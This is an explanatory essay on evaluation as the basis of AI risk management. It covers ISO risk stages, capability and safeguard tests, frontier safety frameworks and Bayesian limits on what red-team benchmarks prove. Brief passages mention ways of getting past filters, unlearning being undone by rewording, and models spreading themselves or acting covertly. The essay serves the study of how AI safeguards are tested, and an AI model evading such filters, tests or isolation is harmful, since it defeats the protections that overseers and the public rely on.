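# Evaluation as the basis of AI risk management, and what happens when measurement is weak

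## What do evaluation, risk management and assurance mean?

AI risk management means identifying what harm an AI system might cause and keeping the chance of that harm at a level somebody has judged acceptable. For the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software and answer questions in chemistry or law, much of this work begins with testing. A developer tests a new model before release and uses the results to decide what protections it needs, who may use it and whether to release it at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, says that companies and governments partly rely on such tests for highly consequential release decisions, and that the tests vary a good deal in quality.

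The vocabulary comes from safety engineers and risk managers, who had their terms long before chatbots existed, and from AI researchers, who developed theirs while testing models. The two sets of terms match poorly, especially in how they use "evaluation".

### The stages of risk management

The usual starting point is ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's guide *Risk management* (2018). It applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. It is guidance only, so no company can be certified for following it. A third edition is at the committee-draft stage and will replace the 2018 text. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies ISO's stages to AI, calling them planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. ISO calls the first stage "scope, context and criteria" and the last "risk treatment".

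Take a company that is about to release a chatbot with a good knowledge of chemistry. In planning, the company writes down what the chatbot is for and who will use it, including uses that nobody intends but anyone could foresee. A student wants help with homework; somebody else wants a poison. The company also sets its risk criteria, the yardstick for judging later on whether a risk is acceptable. Older industries often express these as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Suppose the chatbot company settles on a limit of two serious injuries a year from deliberate misuse. (This figure and the ones that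 follow are invented.)

The next step is identification, in which the company looks for the sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the consequences, and any existing protections. Its staff might work backwards from an injury to its possible causes, or go through a guided list of "what if" questions. They would probably come up with at least two quite different events. In one, a user asks which cleaning products to combine, and the chatbot, because it is bad at chemistry, confidently recommends a mixture that gives off toxic gas. In the other, the chatbot is good enough at chemistry to give a working recipe to a user who wants to hurt people.

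Analysis is the stage at which the company estimates how large each risk is. ISO's official vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces word for word, defines the level of a risk as a combination of consequences and their likelihood. For the malicious user, the sum might go like this. Each year 1,000 people ask the chatbot once for a recipe, meaning harm. The company's chemists test the model with its protections switched off and get a usable recipe in 40 per cent of attempts. One in a hundred people with a usable recipe finds the ingredients and goes through with the attack, and each attack injures five people:

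$$1{,}000 \times 0.40 \times 0.01 \times 5 = 20 \text{ injuries a year}$$

Testing the model supplied one of the four numbers. The company has to get the other three from crime records, expert opinion or guesswork.

The fourth stage, risk evaluation, compares that estimate with the criteria. Twenty is more than two, so the company cannot accept the risk as it stands and moves on to mitigation. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety engineers prefer to design the danger out first, then add guards and protective devices, and use warnings last. The reasoning is that built-in properties tend to last, while guards fail and people ignore instructions. For the chatbot, the company would first remove hazardous chemistry from the training data, then rely on a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and only then on a line in the terms of use. This order is harder to follow in AI than in a factory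 because cleaning training data is expensive and error-prone. Cleaning seems to work for complex scientific knowledge, but much less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

Suppose the company installs a filter, tests again, and now gets a usable recipe in 2 per cent of attempts. The estimate falls to one injury a year, which is under the limit, so the company releases the chatbot and keeps monitoring it. The risk that remains is called residual risk and, according to the ISO vocabulary, can include risks that nobody has identified.

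### Two meanings of "evaluation"

In the ISO vocabulary, risk evaluation means comparing the results of the risk analysis with the risk criteria to determine whether a risk is acceptable or tolerable. This can be done without interacting with the model. In the chatbot example, it was a single comparison of twenty with two.

AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean something else. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines evaluations as systematic assessments of an AI system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. That includes the chemists' session with the chatbot, which belongs to the analysis stage, where Ziosi and colleagues put it. Bengio and colleagues merge the two stages into one component, "risk analysis and evaluation", and list "model evaluation" among the methods for carrying it out. This wording makes the two meanings easy to confuse, though an expert can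 tell them apart. "The model passed its evaluations" sounds like a finding that the risk is acceptable, when it may only mean that the model scored low on a set of chemistry questions. Somebody still has to choose the limit of two injuries, which can't be determined by testing a model. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept risks before a release.

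From here on, "evaluation" by itself means a structured test or study of an AI system, and "risk evaluation" means the step in the standard.

### What the tests measure

Evaluations differ in what they are after, and a good result on one kind says little about the others.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This separates competence (having the ability) from performance (displaying it in a given test). If a chatbot fails to produce a chemical recipe, it may lack the knowledge, it may have refused, or the tester may have worded the request poorly. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and when it is done poorly, the evaluation can underestimate what the model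 can do.

That is why developers try to run these tests before adding the protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls them maximal capability evaluations in its *Issue Brief* on testing before release. Testers may retrain the model slightly, rewrite their prompts and add supporting software to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability. The Forum advises tying that effort to a particular threat, such as a thief who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, rather than assuming an attacker with unlimited resources.

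Safeguard evaluations come afterwards and test the system with its protections on. The 2 per cent figure for the filtered chatbot would come from this kind of test. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to trick the system into misbehaving. The Forum recommends repeating the tests whenever the protections change, the model gets more training or a new tool, or somebody builds it into a larger product. Bengio and colleagues point out that finding no problem does not show that the risk is low, and that the make-up of the red team, the number of attack rounds and the tools available can all affect what the team finds.

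Then there are tendencies, which researchers also call propensities: what a model is inclined to do when it could do several things. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that tendencies need their own mathematics. In the standard model of ability, which comes from educational testing, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with ability $\theta$:

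$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a$ sets how sharply the curve climbs. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. More ability never hurts. A tendency is different, because there can be too much of it as well as too little. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so only a system with a moderate attitude to risk picks the best option. Their model therefore multiplies two curves, one rising past a lower limit $b_l$ and one falling past an upper limit $b_u$:

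$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l)) \, \sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

The result is hill-shaped, and they scale it to peak at 1. In their experiments, they pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, then estimated where each model stood. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

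That is decent evidence that capability scores leave something out, but it falls well short of measuring dangerous tendencies, because the researchers induced the tendencies themselves and one of the four was a preference for red over blue. Another, the habit of making claims about things one doesn't know, is closer to the chatbot's trouble with cleaning products. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits drawn from psychological research on AI.

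Uplift studies include human participants. In the Forum's example, one group gets an AI model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt steps in making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results indicates how much the model adds. If 10 per cent of the chatbot's malicious users would have found a recipe through a search engine anyway, the unfiltered chatbot accounts for 15 of the 20 injuries. This added portion is the marginal risk, and it depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use quite different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If every new model is only slightly riskier than the last, each comparison looks acceptable even as the total risk rises.

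### Why a capability is not a risk

Ziosi and colleagues state that capability assessments concern what a model can do and do not directly measure the risk it poses. In the calculation above, the 40 per cent can lead to injuries only if someone wants to hurt people, can reach the model, can buy the ingredients and has victims within reach. If the same unfiltered chatbot were available only to twenty vetted chemists in a locked laboratory, the risk would nearly vanish, even though the model is unchanged. If restricting sales of a key ingredient cut the success rate from one person in a hundred to one in a thousand, the risk would fall by nine-tenths. If somebody publishes a trick for getting past the filter, or the company connects the chatbot to a service that orders chemicals, the risk rises and the old test score no longer describes the situation. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies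 attend less systematically to deployment context and to affordances, meaning the access and tools a system has, than to capabilities.

A low score does not always mean that a model is safe, either. The user with the cleaning products is in danger because the chatbot answers despite being weak at chemistry. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in a footnote that the limits of a model's capabilities can also threaten safety.

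Still, developers have good reason to watch capabilities so closely. The estimate is a product, so if one factor is zero, the estimate is zero. If the model cannot produce a working recipe, it does not matter how many malicious people ask for one. Convincing evidence that the model lacks this capability would settle the question of deliberate misuse, at least for that recipe, without any guesses about criminals or supply chains. If the model has the capability, the other factors still have to be estimated. The appeal of capability testing therefore depends on whether testers can ever show convincingly that an ability is missing.

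### Controls, safeguards, assurance and thresholds

ISO defines a control as any measure that maintains or changes a risk. This includes policies, devices and working practices, so the chatbot's filter and a rule about who may log in are both controls. According to a note to the definition, controls do not always have the effect people intended or assumed. (AI researchers also use "control" to mean the ability to steer or stop an AI system.) A safeguard is a control built into or around a particular AI system, such as the chatbot's filter. A law restricting the sale of chemicals is a control but not a safeguard.

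Assurance means giving other people justified confidence that a system's risks are managed as its developer claims. The company may be quite sure of its filter, but its customers, its insurer and the government have no reason to share that confidence until they see evidence they can check. Such evidence can include audits and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

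A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stricter safeguards become necessary. An example might be the ability to guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon. Aviation regulators set limits on accidents themselves, whereas a capability threshold limits something that might contribute to one. Ziosi and colleagues call it a proxy for risk and argue that it makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because they are no longer based on a concrete account of how harm would occur.

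Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, policies that link thresholds to evaluations and safeguards for their most capable models. Most of these frameworks centre on if-then commitments, which state what the company will do if a model reaches a given level. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards for it. A model rated "Critical" could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI is to halt further development until its protections meet a higher standard. Sixteen developers promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

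### Foundation or one layer among several?

In an if-then commitment, the evaluation comes first and the other controls depend on its result, so any weakness in the evaluation weakens them too. If the test wrongly puts the chatbot below the threshold, for example, the "then" part never takes effect and the filter may never get built.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an arrangement with no single base. Their diagram of risk management puts governance at the centre, meaning who is responsible for what and who has to report it. They also recommend defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, the others still hold. A company could keep hazardous chemistry out of the training data, check its customers' identities and guard the model against theft without waiting for any test result, and a government could restrict the ingredients. An evaluation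 would then be one more layer, useful but fallible like the rest. But the company would still want to know whether its filter worked, and the 2 per cent figure came from a test. The dispute is therefore about which controls would stay in place, and which would still be worth having, if the tests were wrong or nobody could run them.

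## Which controls depend on evaluation, and which do not?

Many researchers and officials put evaluation first because they think the other controls cannot do without it. They seldom set the reasoning out in full, but it has four premises:

- A control should be proportionate to the risk.
- Judging what is proportionate takes an estimate of the risk.
- Estimating the risk from an AI model takes a measurement of the model.
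- A control is worth only as much as its measured effect.

If all of this is true, a company that cannot test its models cannot choose safeguards sensibly or tell whether its existing ones do any good. The company with the chemistry chatbot would have to guess whether its filter was too strict, about right or far too weak.

### Who makes the argument

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early proposal for basing AI risk management on evaluation. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They called evaluation "critical governance infrastructure" and pointed out that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars also rely on tools for assessing new products. In their plan, test results feed into a risk assessment, which informs or even binds decisions about whether to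 train a model, how to release it, what to tell outsiders and how tightly to secure it. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper published two months later, also recommended risk assessments informed by tests of dangerous capabilities and of how controllable a model is.

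Industry and regulators then adopted the idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the same pattern in the safety frameworks of six large developers, where test results inform decisions about safeguards and further development. Developers of general-purpose AI can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle", and its signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

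The premise about proportion has a legal basis too. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain that any EU measure must be suitable (reasonably effective for a legitimate aim), necessary (no less restrictive way would achieve the same effect) and balanced (its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit). They apply this principle to the requirement that developers run evaluations, but it would also cover an order to restrict access to a model.

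### Four jobs for a test

Evaluation can do four separate jobs for a control, and a control may need one of them without needing the rest.

A control can depend on evaluation because a test result triggers it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one developer's policy that provides for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". A score above the threshold means the model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing.

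The result of a test can also set how strong a control should be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends different levels of protection for different abilities. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, its developer should have restrictions that are hard to get round and precautions against opportunistic theft. If a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon, the policy recommends similar measures that also work against well-funded teams. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has these abilities.

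The third job is checking that the control works. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays a red team to get past its safeguards and records how long this takes. The developer then estimates whether that much effort would deter a novice who wanted to cause harm.

Finally, testing can show when a control needs revising. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps red-teaming after release, because the system will face more attackers once it is public, and strengthens the safeguards before the estimated risk reaches the limit. Shevlane and colleagues add that users find applications and prompts nobody foresaw.

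### Seven controls compared

The table shows how far seven common controls depend on evaluation for each of these four jobs. "Yes" means that little besides evaluation could do the job, and "partly" means that evaluation helps but other evidence could replace it. The entries are judgements about what each control needs. In practice, companies often tie more of their controls to test results than they need to.

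| Control | To trigger it? | To size it? | To check it? | To revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | No | Partly: tests of the model show what a thief would gain | Yes: staged break-ins | Partly: new test results, but also news of new attackers |
| Staged access | No for the first stage, partly for each widening | Partly: tests of the model, or experience with early users | Partly: attempts to get in without permission | Partly: new test results or signs of misuse |
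| Content filters | No | Partly: tests of the model show which topics need blocking | Yes: red-teaming | Partly: more red-teaming, or reports of successful attacks |
| Isolation of test environments | No: it has to come first | Partly: results from earlier models | Yes: attempts to break out | Partly: new abilities or newly found weaknesses |
| Monitoring in use | No | Partly: tests suggest what to look for | Yes: staged misuse, to see whether the monitor catches it | Partly: tests, or misuse that the monitor missed |
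| Incident reporting | No: an incident triggers it | No: the severity of the incident decides | No: drills and audits of the reporting process | No: incidents that went unreported |
| Insurance | No: a law or contract can require it | Partly: tests are one input to the price | No: the insurer pays or does not | Partly: claims, or new test results |

A company can start any of these controls without a test result, so no entry in the first column is a plain yes. The company may still want evidence before it gives more people access to a model.

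A company can secure a model's weights before it has evaluated the model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters or account checks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties that the AI Act places on providers of the most advanced models, and securing the model is a separate duty from evaluating it. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, which the company can calculate from its own records. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes a further requirement to name the kinds of attacker the security should withstand. Test results matter more for deciding how strong the security should be. Protection against the world's best-resourced attackers is so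 demanding that Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects to achieve it, and few companies would attempt this for a model that could do nothing dangerous.

Staged access means releasing a model to a few people, then to more. In Shevlane and colleagues' version, the developer widens access as evidence of safety builds up, and some of that evidence comes from the small early release. Content filters depend more on testing because people constantly try to defeat them. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on current models from seven developers. A filter that nobody has attacked is therefore hard to trust, even if its design is well reasoned.

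Controls usually follow evaluation, but isolation has to come first. Testers need a sealed environment before they test whether a model can break into other computers, so they cannot use the result to decide how well to seal that environment. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself could end with the model spreading. They suggest running the model on machines that nobody else shares, tightly limiting its network access and controlling which tools it can use. Results from weaker models can help testers decide how much isolation they need.

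Monitoring and incident reporting produce evidence, which makes them less dependent on tests done beforehand. They also do less to prevent harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring mainly as a way to detect problems and pass them to somebody who can act, so it protects people only if an alert leads to a timely response. Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong. It can limit further harm and expose weak safeguards, but only a small fraction of reported AI incidents have led to any visible response. (Shevlane and colleagues also use "incident reporting" for developers telling each other about worrying test results, which obviously requires tests.)

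Insurance, unlike the other controls, transfers the cost of harm to somebody else. Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer out of their account of mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm. A government could require every developer to carry insurance, and an insurer could cap its payout, without knowing anything about a particular model. Setting a fair premium is harder because insurers normally rely on past claims, and there are hardly any for the most severe AI harms, so capability tests might matter more than usual. Insurance might reduce harm indirectly if insurers charged less for good safeguards, but they would then need evidence that the safeguards were good.

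### Cheap controls and proportion

Keeping controls proportionate to risk matters most when a control is expensive. Shevlane and colleagues suggest requiring two people to authorise any change to the systems a model runs on. A company could adopt that rule for all its models without first estimating how dangerous each one is. EU proportionality law would not stop it, because it binds public authorities and leaves companies free to take more precautions than they need to.

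A filter that costs little to run may still turn away honest chemists, and halting a training run can be enormously expensive. The case for estimating the risk before adopting such measures is strong, but the estimate does not have to begin with a test of the model. This is because, under Mougan and colleagues' own proposal, requiring a developer to run an evaluation is a measure that must itself be proportionate. If every proportionate measure needed a test to justify it, each test would need an earlier test, and testing could never begin.

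Mougan and colleagues propose starting with early risk indicators: what data the model learned from and how much, how the developer trained it, how many people will use it, and whether anyone can download it. Cheap tests follow, then expensive ones if doubt remains. In their example, an attacker uses AI to find unknown flaws in published software. A test called HonestCyberEval gives the model the exact section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success is only a weak sign of danger, so the regulator might then ask for BountyBench, which imitates the conditions security experts work in, or CyberGym, which covers many more flaws and appears to cost the most to run. Mougan and colleagues add that the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, gives considerable weight to testing until the evaluators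 are confident enough.

### Estimating risk without testing the model

A company can sometimes limit harm without knowing what its model can do. In the chatbot example, one in a hundred people with a usable recipe carried out an attack, each attack injured five people, and the company was willing to accept two injuries a year. Suppose the company never tests the chatbot and assumes the worst, that every request from a malicious user produces a usable recipe. If $N$ malicious users reach the chatbot each year, the company stays within its limit as long as

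$$N \times 1 \times 0.01 \times 5 \le 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le 40.$$

The company might well keep the number under 40 by selling only to laboratories it had checked, and it would not need a capability test to set that access rule. But this works only if customers do not share their accounts and nobody steals the weights. The other two numbers may also depend on how capable the model is. A very capable chatbot might help users find the ingredients, so that more than one in a hundred succeeded, or suggest a poison that injured more than five people. Restricting access therefore makes a capability test less important, but not knowing what the model can do could still lead to harm.

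Developers can also assess risk using evidence other than model evaluations. The EU Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists model evaluation as one of five elements of risk analysis. The others include gathering information that does not depend on the model, working out how harm might occur, and estimating the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer's risk-tracking system only 50 per cent because it tracked little besides capability levels. One threshold in Anthropic's policy depends partly on how a system is used. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act independently and covertly. A company can check its own permissions to see what access it has given a system.

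None of these sources fully replaces a test. Ziosi and colleagues note that incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports and may favour incidents that attracted publicity over those that were most likely or most severe. An unreleased model has no incidents in public use, and for a rare catastrophe the first report would come too late. Experts can fill some of the gaps with estimates, but Ziosi and colleagues say that researchers have not yet properly explored how far this works for the most advanced AI.

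A capability score cannot express risk by itself, and Ziosi and colleagues add that developers have little guidance on combining it with the other inputs to a risk estimate. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that drawing a conclusion about risk from a test score requires expert judgement and knowledge of the wider context. So the premise that estimating risk requires measuring the model is too strong. A capability test is often the best evidence about one part of the estimate, but its value to a decision-maker depends on the other parts. Shevlane and colleagues themselves called evaluation necessary but "not sufficient", and named theoretical study of a model's training incentives as another way to assess risk.

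### Does an untested control have any value?

The remaining premise, that a control is worth only its measured effect, conflates the control's effect with the evidence for it. A filter that blocks nine in ten dangerous requests protects people whether or not anyone has measured that rate. Measuring it gives the company a reason to rely on the filter, which matters a great deal if the company is about to release a model that would be dangerous without it.

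In older industries, much of the evidence that a control works comes from long experience. Engineers know roughly how often a pressure valve sticks, for example. Ziosi and colleagues find that the equivalent evidence for AI controls is severely limited, because many are new and some have no sustained record in real use.

Defenders of evaluation can fairly point out that a company that puts the same safeguards on every model, without using capability thresholds, still has to test those safeguards. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, shows why. Existing methods suppress the knowledge in most situations, but attackers can easily recover it by rewording their requests or retraining the model. A company could therefore apply unlearning to all its models and still be badly wrong about how safe they are. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such fragile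 measures can create unjustified confidence and lead to releases that the evidence does not support.

That reply succeeds and is the strongest part of the dependence argument. But it shows only that safeguards need testing, and a company can test them without settling how dangerous its model is.

### Testing the model and testing the safeguard

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish both pre-mitigation evaluations, which test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and post-mitigation evaluations, which test the protected version.

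Whether a chatbot is safe to release depends on both results. If the unprotected chatbot has no dangerous knowledge of chemistry and the protected version refuses dangerous questions anyway, Bowen and colleagues would consider it probably safe to offer the chatbot online and even to publish its weights. If the chatbot lacks that knowledge but tries to help with every poison request, it may still be safe to release, but the company has learned that its safeguards would be inadequate for a more knowledgeable successor. A chatbot that has the dangerous knowledge and reliably refuses to share it may be safe to offer through the company's own servers, with restrictions. Publishing its weights would not be safe, and the company would have to invest in preventing their theft, since a thief could get the knowledge without the refusals. If the chatbot has the knowledge and shares it, the company should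 not release it in any form until the safeguards are stronger.

The two tests are easy to confuse. Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' published evaluations in early 2025 and found that few covered both versions of a model. Meta had described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests, so a low score would not have shown that they lacked the skill.

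The tests also differ in what they need to establish. A capability test has to support a conclusion about a harm that testers cannot bring about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a biological weapon. Testers cannot let an amateur build one to see whether AI helps, so they may settle for something like a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. Testing a filter can be simpler, because testers only need to check whether a forbidden answer got out. They don't need a dangerous model to do this, and Bowen and colleagues recommend testing refusals on harmless models as preparation for later ones.

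Simpler tests can still be inconclusive. New ways around safeguards keep appearing, so Bowen and colleagues treat the harm found in a post-mitigation test as a minimum. Testers also have to take the model into account. Clymer and colleagues score each answer against what the unprotected model would have given, and they have to assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. That assumption matters for refusals, which come from the model itself, but much less for an identity check at the login page.

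Once a developer finds that its model is dangerous, it can no longer argue that the model is unable to do harm. In Clymer and colleagues' account, its case for safety then rests largely on tests of the safeguards. A developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous can assume that it is and rely on safeguards in the same way. If the assumption is wrong, the developer wastes money and annoys some honest users. Uncertainty about the safeguards is harder to deal with, because the equally cautious assumption is that they do not work. The developer can then do little except restrict access to the model, or keep it unreleased and well guarded.

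## How much can a test result tell a decision-maker?

A developer wants to know when it can do without costly safeguards. Suppose it has a sound test for a dangerous capability and knows how often the test is wrong. Real tests seldom meet that standard because AI systems are hard to measure, but the assumption makes it possible to calculate the most a result could contribute to the decision.

### From a result to a probability

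A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe models that it passes. In this invented example, the sensitivity is 60 per cent and the specificity is 90 per cent. Before testing, the developer puts the chance that its new model is dangerous at 10 per cent, an estimate that statisticians call the prior.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models like this one are dangerous, and the test flags 60 of them and passes the other 40. Of the 900 safe models, it passes 810 and wrongly flags 90. Then 40 of the 850 models that pass are dangerous (4.7 per cent), compared with 60 of the 150 that are flagged (40 per cent).

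Bayes' rule gives the answer for any prior $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-s)\,\pi}{(1-s)\,\pi + c\,(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.047$$

A pass roughly halves the chance that a model is dangerous. It can't lower the chance much further because dangerous models also pass fairly often, 40 per cent of the time compared with 90 per cent for safe ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 0.44. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by this ratio, lowering them from 1:9 to about 1:20.

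### When a result changes the decision

Whether 4.7 per cent is low enough depends on the costs. Suppose safeguards cost 5 million dollars and fully prevent the harm, while releasing a dangerous model without them costs 100 million dollars. If the chance of danger is $p$, going without safeguards costs $100p$ million dollars on average, so the developer should use them whenever $p$ is above 5 per cent. It should therefore use them before the test, when $p$ is 10 per cent, but can drop them after a pass, which lowers $p$ to slightly below the threshold.

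| Policy | Average spending on safeguards | Average cost of harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use safeguards | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always use safeguards | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Drop them after a pass, 55% sensitivity | 0.725 | 4.5 | 5.225 |
| Drop them after a pass, 60% sensitivity | 0.75 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Drop them after a pass, perfect test | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The test saves 0.25 compared with always using safeguards, while a perfect test would save 4.5. Decision theorists call the saving from a test the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the reduction in expected loss from making the best use of a signal, and notes that it is never negative because the decision-maker can ignore the signal. If running the test costs more than 0.25, the developer would do better to skip it and use the safeguards.

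At 55 per cent sensitivity, there is still a 5.3 per cent chance of danger after a pass, which is over the limit. The developer should therefore keep the safeguards whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision. If the developer drops them after a pass, its average loss is 5.225, which is higher than if it had never tested.

The value of the test is just as sensitive to the prior. If the chance of danger starts at 11 per cent instead of 10, a pass on the original test lowers it only to 5.2 per cent, and the safeguards should stay. Nobody can estimate the chance that a new model is dangerous to within one percentage point. The value also depends on what the safeguards cost, and testing helps most when the developer would otherwise find it hard to choose. If the safeguards cost 10, the same test saves 4.5. If they cost less than 4.7, a pass doesn't justify dropping them, and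 if they cost more than 40, the developer wouldn't pay for them even after a failed test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a general condition of this kind. A pass justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L \times O_0}$$

where $O_0$ is the prior odds of danger and $L$ is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. In the example, wrongly dropping the safeguards costs an extra 95 and wrongly keeping them costs 5, so $L$ is 19 and $\tau$ is 0.47. The test with 60 per cent sensitivity meets that at 0.44, and the one with 55 per cent misses it at 0.50. Kaur also considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. For that regulator, $\tau$ is 0.01, so a pass has to be a hundred times likelier from a safe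 model than from a dangerous one.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats danger as all or nothing and assumes that the safeguards always work. It also assumes that somebody knows the numbers. To measure sensitivity, testers need what Kaur calls positive controls, which are reference models known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories often build such models but almost never report how frequently their tests detect the capability.

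The figure of 100 for the harm is even harder to estimate. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of multiplication as in the chatbot example to estimate the harm that AI adds. For cybercrime, they started from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They supplied most of the other inputs themselves as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure.

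The company making the decision may also bear only part of the damage. If it bears a tenth, it loses 10 instead of 100 from a dangerous release without safeguards. Its expected loss after a failed test is then 4, which is less than the price of the safeguards, so it would skip them whatever the result. The test result is therefore worthless to the company, although it would matter a great deal to everyone else.

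Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer tests a model up to three times, making a superficial change after each failure and stopping at the first pass. If the test's errors are independent, a dangerous model passes 78 per cent of the time, and the chance that a model reported as passing is dangerous rises from 4.7 to 8 per cent.

Some of the omitted factors favour testing. A result that cannot change this decision may still show where the safeguards need to be strongest, help the developer anticipate problems with its next model or give an outsider something to check.

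### Rare failures and the rule of three

So far the test has given a single verdict on each model. Many questions about safeguards and tendencies are instead about a rate, such as how often a filter lets a poison recipe through. Testers run trials and count the failures, and the best possible result is zero.

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

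$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. The confidence figure means a system with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, because calculating that chance would require a prior.

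In the chemistry chatbot example, the company needs more trials as the number of people injured in each attack rises. On the earlier figures, the company stays within its limit of two injuries a year if the filter fails no more than 4 per cent of the time, and 75 clean trials would be enough to support a claim that the failure rate is that low. If each attack injured 5,000 people instead of five, the filter could fail no more than four times in 100,000, and the company would need 75,000 clean trials.

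Kaur applies this arithmetic to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A result with no harmful answers puts an upper bound of 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174, on the failure rate. A model that gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 requests would still have a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520. The benchmark's sensitivity to such models is therefore only 41 per cent, lower than that of the test in the invented example. For models that fail once in 10,000 requests, it is about 5 per cent. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

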